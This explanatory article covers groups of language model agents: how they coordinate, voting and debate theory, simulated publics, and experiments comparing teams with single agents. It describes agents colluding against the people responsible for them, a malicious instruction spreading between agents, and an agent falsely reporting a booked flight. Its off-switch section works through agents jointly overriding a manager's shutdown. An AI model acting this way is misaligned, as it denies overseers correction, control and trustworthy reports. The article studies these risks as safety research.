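# Groups of language model agents: how they coordinate, how they are used to simulate public reactions, and what can go wrong

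## What a group of language model agents is

A group of language model agents, or multi-agent system, consists of two or more AI programs that each run on a language model and can affect one another's information or actions. Language models are the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some groups have thousands of agents. Companies and researchers use them for tasks that are too large for a single agent or would take it too long, such as gathering material from hundreds of web pages or looking for security flaws in code. Researchers also have models speak for large numbers of imagined people to estimate how a real public would answer a question or react to a proposal.

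### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It works in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token takes computing time, so developers count tokens to measure how much computing a task takes.

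A language model on its own can only answer. It becomes an agent when a developer places it in a loop and gives it tools, which are commands such as "search the web", "read this file" or "run this program". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: plan, act and observe. The model writes out what to do next, ordinary software carries out the command, and the result goes back to the model as more text to read. Reid and colleagues call the software around the model the harness. A developer can set up the harness to require a person's approval before a command runs. Words like "plan" are shorthand here for output that would look like planning if a person had written it.

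*How the agent loop works*, a page in the developer documentation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the relevant files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. All three pass. On the fourth turn, the model writes an answer without requesting a tool, which ends the loop. A developer can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. Without a cap, an agent with a vague task can run for a long time.

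Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe the loop mathematically in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. An agent holds a history *h*, which at the start contains only the task. The model turns the history into an action, *a* = π(*h*). The environment, meaning whatever the tools act on, returns an observation, *o* = E(*a*). The harness then adds the pair (*a*, *o*) to the end of *h*, and the cycle repeats. An agent's next action therefore depends only on its model, its history and chance. Two copies of one model can behave differently if their histories differ, which is why Reid and colleagues count every running copy as a separate agent.

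The history has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Instructions, tool results and the model's earlier output all accumulate there. When the window is nearly full, Anthropic's harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit a specific instruction from early in the work. Developers therefore give agents a memory outside the window, often just files that the agent can write to and read later. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research product whose lead agent saves its plan to such a memory at the start, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens.

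A trace is the full record of a run. Anthropic counts the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results as part of the trace, and treats the outcome separately. For example, an agent may write at the end of its trace that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### How several agents are joined

Reid and colleagues consider several agents a system when the behaviour of one can depend on another. The channel between them matters less and is often ordinary. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has an experimental feature for teams of agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each agent's mailbox is a file on the user's computer that receives messages from the other agents. The team also shares a list of tasks, and the software locks a task while an agent claims it so that two agents do not take the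 same one. For an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a virtual computer each and one shared forum. A large group like this, working at the same time and usually made up of copies of one model, is called a swarm. The agents in the AI Village, a public experiment that Kozobarich describes as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, had a group chat, email and shared documents.

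Through any of these channels, an agent receives text and nothing else. It has no access to another agent's history, only to what the other agent wrote and the software delivered. Designing a group is therefore largely a matter of deciding which text reaches which context window. Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, here for a group of *n* agents, not counting an orchestrator or aggregator:

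| Arrangement | Who exchanges text | How the group reaches an answer | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent copies | Each agent sends its answer to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the answers or counts them as votes | *n* |
| Orchestrator with subagents | The orchestrator and each subagent | The orchestrator combines the results and may order another round | *n* |
| Peers | Every agent and every other agent | The agents discuss in rounds until they agree, or vote | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 |
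| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each subagent, plus some pairs of subagents | The orchestrator decides | *n* plus the extra pairs |

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines what they return. Peers have no fixed hierarchy. Large groups of peers are hard to run partly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of peers. Three peers form 3 pairs, and 45 peers form 990. A shared forum can replace 990 separate conversations, but each agent must then find the posts that concern it.

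Voting removes a mistake that only a minority of the agents make, but if the agents are copies of one model and all make the same mistake, the vote confirms it. In their tests of independent copies, Kim and colleagues had the aggregator join the answers together instead of holding a vote, so that they could measure the effect of parallel work alone. Researchers also use the label "multi-agent" differently. Kim and colleagues apply it to copies that never exchange a message, whereas Reid and colleagues distinguish a multi-agent system from several agents running separately.

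Commercial products often use something simpler than any of these. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two options: a manager that calls on specialists but stays in control, and a handoff, in which a specialist takes over the conversation. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found handoffs in tightly restricted customer-facing systems. In these systems, a first agent passes a query to a specialist along with the full original text, so little can get lost. Often only one agent is active at a time. They rarely found organisations that deliberately connected different agents. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

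Cost partly explains this restraint. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that an agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many as a chat.

### One report, three arrangements

Suppose a town's engineers want to check a 40-page report on the water network for errors before publishing it. The length of the pipes is 412 kilometres on page 6 but 421 kilometres on page 31.

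A single agent reads all 40 pages into one context window. Both figures are in the same history, so the model can notice that they differ. But the history also includes everything else the agent reads, such as each web page it opens to check a reference. If the window fills up, the harness may summarize the early work as "pages 1 to 13 checked, no errors found", and the agent will no longer have the 412 in its context when it reaches page 31.

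If an orchestrator splits the report by pages among three subagents, each starts with a fresh history. In Anthropic's design, a subagent does not see the orchestrator's earlier turns and sends back only its final response. The first subagent reads 412 and the third reads 421, and neither figure looks wrong by itself. Both subagents report no errors, so the orchestrator passes the report. The engineers could prevent this by having every subagent return a list of all figures with their page numbers. Or the orchestrator could split the work by type of error, with one subagent checking figures, one references and one wording, much as Anthropic suggests separate reviewers for the security, speed and test coverage of a piece of code. The subagent checking figures would then read both pages. The drawback is that the group reads the report three times.

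A subagent has little information beyond the orchestrator's instructions, so its work depends heavily on them. In an early version of Anthropic's research product, the orchestrator gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

With three peers and the same split by pages, each agent sees its starting prompt, its own part of the report and any messages it receives. The third peer can find the contradiction by asking the first what length its pages give for the network. It has to ask, because no agent has read both pages. Messages can also spread errors. If the second peer wrongly announces that 421 is the official figure, the claim enters the other two agents' histories, and they may accept it. Someone also has to write the final list of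 errors. Anthropic's agent teams keep a lead for this, which makes them closer to the hybrid in the table than to a group of equals. Their software also labels each message from another agent as such, and a teammate cannot grant a permission that only the user may give.

Kim and colleagues see a general trade-off in this. A single agent keeps everything in one stream of memory. A group can explore several directions at once, but its agents must condense what they learn into messages, which loses detail.

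### From workers to a simulated public

The same models can imitate people. A persona is a description of the person the model is to speak for, such as their age, job and views. It can be very short. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) used only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson". In one prompt, Ms. Olson has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the text stops just before her answer, which the model fills in. Changing the name in the prompt creates a new participant.

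When there are only a few possible answers, the researchers do not need to run the prompt many times. They can take the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer and divide it by the sum over all permitted answers. If "accepts the offer" comes to 0.7 and "rejects it" to 0.3, the simulation predicts that this persona would accept in 70 per cent of runs. This kind of survey needs no loop or tools, and the personas never interact, so they are independent copies in the table's terms. A simulated town meeting requires more than this because the personas have to read and answer one another, as peers do.

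A persona differs from the roles that working agents often receive. An agent playing devil's advocate is there to improve the result, and it doesn't matter whether a real devil's advocate would have said the same thing. A persona in a simulated public should answer as real people would, even when they would be wrong. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants for quantities that few people know, such as the melting point of aluminium. With the newer models they tested, including GPT-4, most participants gave perfectly correct figures. Those answers would be welcome from an agent checking a report, but they are wrong as predictions of what members of the public would say.

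### Early history

Both uses took shape in 2022 and 2023. Aher and colleagues first released their method in 2022, around the time Argyle and colleagues proposed having a model answer survey questions as members of different demographic groups. In 2023 the Generative Agents project placed characters with memories and daily routines in a small simulated town. Other systems were built to do work. Role-play projects such as CAMEL had one copy of a model issue instructions and another carry them out. Debate systems had several copies answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own.

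These systems came before the rapid improvement in agents' abilities, which Reid and colleagues say began in late 2024 and attribute largely to training for planning and tool use. According to Kim and colleagues, researchers have mostly tested groups on self-contained questions, where there is nothing to explore and no action to undo. So a group's success in debating a mathematics problem is weak evidence of how well agents will work together when they spend hours changing the same code.

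### Failures, and the evidence about them

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with a shared goal fail to achieve it together, as when three subagents pass a report that contradicts itself. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals do damage by failing to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in ways that the people responsible for them do not want, for instance by keeping prices high in a market where they should compete. A simulated public can also fail by giving a false picture of the real one.

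The evidence on how often any of this happens, and why, varies widely in kind and strength. Theoretical results show what follows from assumptions about the agents' goals and information, but not how often those assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can show that the arrangement itself caused a difference if the single agent had the same tools and budget as the group, but only for the tasks and models tested. Traces show at which step a run went wrong, but not how another arrangement would have performed. Working deployments and open-ended trials capture the length and messiness of real work, but they usually lack a matched comparison, and many of the accounts come from the companies that built the systems. An investigation of an incident proves that something can happen and may explain how, but a single case can't show how often it happens.

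A prototype simulated public shows that someone can build a system to forecast reactions, not that the forecasts are right. To test the forecasts, researchers have to compare simulated answers with those of real people, in a survey or an actual deliberation. The result holds for the questions and the population they compared.

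## What theory predicts about groups of models

There are theoretical reasons to expect a group of agents to do either better or worse than a single agent. Most of the arguments are short and based on probability. Their conclusions differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how the agents' mistakes are related and what a single agent could have done instead.

### Majority voting

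Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one agent's error gives no information about the others. The majority is right whenever at least three agents are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309, since there are ten ways to choose the three. The probability is 0.360 for exactly four and 0.168 for all five. Adding these, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With fifteen such agents, the majority would be right 95 per cent of the time.

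The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions: two options, one vote each, equally competent voters who are right more often than not, and independence. If the voters are usually wrong, a majority vote is wrong more often than a single voter. For example, if five independent agents are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 32 per cent of the time.

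When there are more than two possible answers, a group can vote for the right one even if each agent is right less than half the time. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that the right answer only has to be each agent's most likely answer. For example, if each agent has a 40 per cent chance of giving the right answer and a 20 per cent chance of giving each of three wrong ones, a large group of independent agents will almost certainly choose correctly.

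### When agents make the same mistakes

Language models often violate the independence assumption. Suppose that on 60 per cent of questions all five agents copy a single draw, and on the rest they answer independently. The group is then right 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.837 ≈ 75 per cent of the time. Adding agents helps only on the questions where they don't copy, so even an unlimited number would reach 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1 = 82 per cent, less than the 83.7 per cent that five independent agents reach.

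The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of independent votes that would vary as much as the group's votes do. The share of correct votes among *n* independent agents, each right with probability *p*, has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the errors of every pair of agents have correlation *r*, *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that this variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective sample size is therefore *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). In the copying example, *r* is 0.6, so the five votes are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent votes. The effective sample size never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the group is.

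Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A label counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, although differences in difficulty explained no more than 14 per cent of the shortfall.

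A panel with a low effective size can still outperform each of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 model judges checking product data were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family to the panel helped more than adding another prompt for a family already on it.

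Swarms usually consist of copies of one model, which is the least favourable case. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept items such as programs and solutions to mathematics problems. When they sampled one model repeatedly, the median correlation of its errors was 1.00 on a related scale, and a majority of three samples was barely better than one. But Choi and colleagues found that a vote among five copies of one small model raised its accuracy on arithmetic from 81 to 99 per cent. The form of the answer may explain much of the difference. Wrong answers to a sum scatter over many values, so the right one easily gets the most votes, but when agents can only accept or reject, all the wrong votes go to the same option.

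Shared mistakes are especially harmful when agents check one another's work. Suppose each of five checkers wrongly passes a faulty program 25 per cent of the time, and a program goes ahead only if all five pass it. Independent checkers would let through 0.1 per cent of faulty programs. If all five shared a single verdict on 60 per cent of programs and judged the rest independently, they would let through 15 per cent.

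### Does discussion add anything?

Debates between agents usually run for several rounds and end in a vote. Choi and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the discussion from that of the vote.

In the mathematical model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and the weights determine how likely it is to give that answer. After each round, the agent counts the answers it can see, including its own, and adds each answer's count to that answer's weight. Suppose five identical agents all see one another and start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.7. On average, 3.5 of the five answers will be right and 1.5 wrong. The new weights then average 10.5 and 4.5, and 10.5/15 is again 0.7. Four right answers would raise the probability to 11/15, or about 0.73, and two would lower it to 9/15, or 0.6, but the gains and losses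 cancel on average. Such a process is called a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present one.

Debate can even make the final vote less accurate. After one round, all five agents have read the same five answers, so their probabilities rise or fall together. In this example, averaged over all possible first-round outcomes, a vote after the debate is right 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for a vote before it.

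The proof requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it can see. This holds for identical agents that all see one another, but it can fail for three agents in a line, because the middle one sees more answers than the other two. Choi and colleagues also assume that all agents answer at the same time. Most importantly, the agents in the model count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a wrong answer is just as persuasive as a right one. The conclusion depends on this last assumption, which would be wrong if good arguments tend to win.

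Choi and colleagues tested the prediction on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate, then vote | Five rounds of debate, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

With three GPT-4 agents on four of the tests, debate and voting scored within two percentage points of each other. Individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level on most tests, as the theory predicts, but on formal logic the Qwen agents fell from 49 to 40 per cent over five rounds. The theory doesn't explain this drop. It might have happened because agents gave in to a mistaken majority, a behaviour that later experiments examine directly.

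The theory also implies that debate should help if something favours right answers over wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing their answers once they were right, five rounds of debate raised the Qwen group's accuracy to 83 per cent. This method requires knowing the right answer in advance. A practical alternative, in which agents sometimes adopted the majority's previous answer, improved on ordinary debate but never quite reached the 76.9 per cent accuracy of a plain vote.

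Other researchers have looked for signals available in practice. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the model so that agents give more weight to confident answers. The expected belief in the right answer then rises from round to round, but only if agents tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides debate's gain over voting into three parts. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, and at least one agent had the right answer on 10 of the other 30. If debate recovers 5 of those 10 answers, produces 1 right answer that no agent had at first, and overturns 4 correct majorities, the net gain is 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 questions. Debate therefore needs agents that get different questions right and a way to recognise the right answers.

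Zhao and colleagues found no gain from debate with one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, but a persistent gain with a newer one, Qwen3-4B. In their main comparison, which used equal computing budgets, ordinary debate with the newer model averaged 74.8 per cent accuracy, while a vote among 20 samples averaged 71.6 per cent. Most of that difference comes from one set of 60 questions on moral judgements, where accuracy rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The experiments show that debate can depart from the neutral model, but they are weak evidence that it usually does.

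### One full context or several partial ones

A group may beat one of its members and still lose to a single agent that has the whole group's budget. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent would have in its context, and *M* the messages that agents in a group write on the basis of *C*. Since *M* comes entirely from *C*, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

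*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is the amount of information one quantity contains about another. A message can leave out information from its source, but it cannot add information about the answer that the source lacked. In the water report example, the full text included both conflicting lengths, and the message "no errors found" contained neither.

The inequality compares the best possible use of *C* with the best possible use of *M*, but a real model may fail to find something in its context. According to *PACE* (2026), the argument applies in practice only if the group and the single agent have the same number of tokens for reasoning and the single agent does not get worse as its context grows. Tran and Kiela tested the second condition by damaging the contexts, hiding some of the text and replacing other parts. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reports that the group did better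 than the single agent once the damage was heavy. The argument is therefore strongest for problems that fit comfortably into one context window, and weak when the material is too large for one agent.

### Long chains and large groups

Many tasks consist of steps that depend on one another. If each of ten steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time and any failure ruins the result, the whole chain succeeds 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent of the time. A handoff between agents can add another step that can fail, but a single agent's work is also a chain of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a small gain in reliability per step makes much longer tasks possible. A chain becomes more likely to fail than succeed after 14 steps at 95 per cent reliability per step, and after 69 steps at 99 per cent.

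The formula assumes that steps fail independently and are equally hard, and that no one corrects mistakes. All three assumptions are doubtful. Models sometimes correct their own errors, and *LEAD* (2026) found that in long puzzles the errors cluster on a few hard steps. Extra agents would then be most useful at those steps.

A second agent can also act as a checker. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of errors, never rejects correct work, and sends each faulty step back for one more attempt. Each step now succeeds 98.8 per cent of the time, and the ten-step chain succeeds 89 per cent of the time. If the checker tends to miss the same errors the worker makes, and catches only 20 per cent of them, the chain succeeds 66 per cent of the time. The controlled tests in the next section measure how far errors actually grow as they pass through a group.

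Communication also grows faster than the group itself. A group of *n* peers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling its size roughly quadruples both the number of pairs and the total amount of reading. Choi and colleagues limited each answer to 512 tokens. At that length, each agent in a group of fifty would have up to about 25,000 tokens of other agents' answers to read in every round, and the group as a whole would have up to about 1.25 million.

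A group can avoid this drawback of connecting every agent to every other. When Choi and colleagues let each agent see only some of the others, two rounds of debate with the Qwen model averaged 73.3 per cent, almost the same as with full connections. Using an orchestrator also avoids the drawback, but all the information then has to pass through the orchestrator's context window.

### Divided work and verified answers

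The calculations for voting and debate assume that every agent attempts the same question and that the group judges the answers without outside help. In practice, the case for using groups often depends on giving agents different tasks and checking their answers from outside the group.

Dividing the work saves time and keeps each agent's context short. Four agents that read 50 documents each can finish in about a quarter of the time that one agent needs for all 200. The voting formulas leave out this benefit because each agent does a different task. They also leave out the main risk, that the agents misunderstand how their parts fit together. *PACE* includes divided contexts and parallel tool use among the cases where the data processing argument may not apply to a group.

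Verification makes a larger difference. Suppose 20 independent agents try to write a program, each succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, and a reliable set of tests shows which programs work. The group needs only one correct program, and the chance that at least one agent succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. In mathematics, a proof checker can take the place of the tests. Correlated errors reduce the benefit. If the agents all produce the same program on 60 per cent of tasks and work independently on the rest, the chance falls to 41 per cent. The tests also have to be sound, because each attempt is another chance to produce a wrong program that passes.

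*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) explains the difference in terms of information. A round of discussion that uses only the previous round's answers cannot add information about the evidence, and summaries or votes tend to lose some. A source with direct access to the evidence, such as a test run, a measurement, or an agent that goes back to the original documents, can add information at any point.

### Ways in which groups can fail

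Interacting agents can do harm as well as give wrong answers. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure that can cause such harm: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on rules they describe as Indian, under which drivers pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Either rule works well if everyone follows it, but the agents had no chance to agree on one beforehand. A single message might have been enough for them to do so.

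Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for another. Fishing fleets that exhaust a shared stock are an example. An example of collusion is the German petrol market, where competing stations' pricing software appears to have kept prices high. The researchers expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may also be better at exploiting others or at coordinating against the public.

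They also identify seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The examples of the sale and the bluffing agents below are invented, and the others are adapted from cases in their report.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | A buyer's and a seller's agent each hide their price limit and miss a deal that suits both |
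| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links alters the whole group | A false claim spreads as agents pass on one another's messages |
| Selection pressures | Training or customers' choices favour harmful behaviour | Firms keep the agents that win most negotiations, and these are the ones that bluff |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to one another create feedback loops | In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading helped US share prices plunge within minutes |
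| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or cannot undo a commitment | An automated system retaliates after a false alarm, and no one can call it off |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | Models that are safe separately complete a forbidden task when someone combines them |
| Multi-agent security | The group gives attackers new openings | A malicious instruction spreads from one agent to the next |

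The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim the list is complete. It helps people who build or test a group decide what to look for, but it gives no probabilities.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible on their own can fail to be corrigible as a group. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, correct it or switch it off. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, so these tests are not enough to show that a group is safe.

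The analysis starts with a single agent that can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. Acting has some value to the person, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of zero. The agent has only an estimate of the value of acting, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The person knows the true value but sometimes chooses badly, and *β* describes how often. Waiting is useful because the person will usually block a harmful action, but the person may also block a good one. If the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve, waiting is the best option exactly when |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*. An agent that is very sure of its estimate, or that deals with a very unreliable person, does better by deciding for itself.

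Now two agents under one marketing manager each control an advertising campaign. An agent acts by launching its campaign and overriding the manager's off switch. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their combined value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent estimates the mean value of its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48, with *σ* and *β* both equal to 1. The limit for waiting is therefore 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were off. The table gives the value each agent expects, with agent 1 first.

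| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 is off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 expects 0.39. It would expect 0.41 by acting, because the manager could then no longer choose to run only campaign 2. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Neither can then do better by changing its choice alone, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in the table. Both agents override the manager, although each would have waited if it were the only agent. Both want the outcome that is best for the firm and differ only in their estimates.

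Corrigibility carries over when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution is then the same whatever the first agent chooses, so it doesn't affect which choice is better. Agrawal and colleagues show that this result holds for any number of agents but breaks down easily. If running both campaigns adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent with an estimate of 0.40 must value its own contribution at 0.55 when the other acts. This is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent no longer waits.

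An earlier version of the paper has a milder example. Two countries' cyber-defence systems each get 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, the one that waits gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. Agrawal and colleagues count this group as incorrigible because a bad equilibrium exists, even though a better one is available. Their definition therefore covers groups that could override people, including some that wouldn't.

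The advertising result depends on narrow margins. The agents' estimates are close to the limit, and agent 1 gains only 0.02 by being the first to stop waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining values. But their agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and maximise expected value exactly, which language models do not reliably do. Communication could help the agents settle on waiting, or let them mislead one another. The result also depends on agents being able to override the person. A harness that runs no command without approval removes that option, so the agents' estimates of each other no longer decide whether the person has a say.

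## Controlled tests of whether teams beat single agents

Theory does not settle whether teams beat single agents in practice, because that depends on how often real models share mistakes and how much their messages leave out. Experiments that fix the task and vary only the team come closest to an answer. Kim and colleagues, whose four group arrangements appear in the first section, ran the largest one and reported it in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025, revised 2026).

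### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues gave the same tasks to a single agent, independent copies, an orchestrator with subagents, a group of peers and a hybrid. They tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. The tasks came from six benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Sonnet 3.7 was no longer available for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The tools and task wording stayed the same throughout. To keep budgets equal, they limited the total number of steps, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team.

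| Benchmark | Task | Single agent, per cent solved | Independent copies | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Research for a junior financial analyst | 34.9 | +57% | +81% |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9 | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8 | −35% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2 | −15% | −3% |
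| Terminal-Bench | Administering computers by typed command | 34.4 | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | −70% | −50% |

The last two columns give changes relative to the single agent. On PlanCraft, a fall of 50 per cent means that the orchestrator's team solved 28.2 per cent of tasks, compared with 56.8 per cent for the single agent. Peers beat the single agent by 9 per cent at web research and 6 per cent at office work, more than either of the designs in those columns. On PlanCraft they did better than both designs but still scored about 42 per cent below the single agent. The average change over all benchmarks and group designs was −0.3 per cent, but hardly any individual results were close to that.

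The traces help explain the extremes. One PlanCraft task was to make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one subagent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe takes one step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three subagents contributed only messages. In the finance tasks, a single agent went through news and company filings one after another and covered too little. With an orchestrator, one subagent covered news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on the company's operations, and none had to wait for the others.

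The single agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help. Once the single agent solved more than about 45 per cent of tasks, adding agents usually lowered the score. This threshold correctly predicted the result for 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. It doesn't fit the result on Workbench, where peer agents improved on a single agent that already solved 63 per cent of tasks.

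Chance may also account for part of the pattern. On the two software benchmarks, Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. If a single agent lands above the threshold because it happened to do well on its 20 tasks, a team with ordinary luck will seem to have made things worse. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the 2026 journal version of the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

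The study also gives an error multiplier for each design, which estimates from traces the extra work that coordination failures cause. With a single agent set at 1, the multiplier is 4.4 for an orchestrator with subagents, 5.1 for the hybrid, 7.8 for peers and 17.2 for independent copies. The differences in wrong answers are much smaller. Independent copies failed on 63.0 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. The order of the designs is plausible, since an orchestrator can compare results and reject one, while the aggregator in this experiment only joined them together. But when Kim and colleagues put the multiplier into a statistical model alongside other measures of coordination, it had no detectable effect of its own on success.

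That statistical model has 20 parameters, covering the language model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. It accounts for 37 per cent of the variation in success among combinations not used to fit it. A simpler version, with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, accounts for 36 per cent, so the measures of coordination barely improve forecasts of how many tasks a system will solve.

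The full model is better at ranking the five designs. It picked the best one for 87 per cent of the combinations left out, compared with 20 per cent for a random guess and 54 per cent for a rule based only on the language model's ability. However, all of those combinations came from the same six benchmarks. When the researchers left out a whole benchmark, the full model predicted success rates on it poorly. A company with a new kind of task would still have to run its own comparison.

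### Why budgets have to be equal

A team can beat a single agent simply because it uses more computation. Suppose five agents use 1,000 tokens each and solve more problems than one agent that uses 1,000. With the same 5,000 tokens as the team, the single agent could have reasoned for longer, or made five attempts and taken a vote. The small models that Choi and colleagues tested did better with such a vote than with debate.

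In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that required combining several facts. They fixed the total number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning before its answer. The teams were: a planner with workers in sequence, workers on parallel subtasks, specialists with different roles, debaters, and several independent attempts with a judge. They ran the comparison on four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

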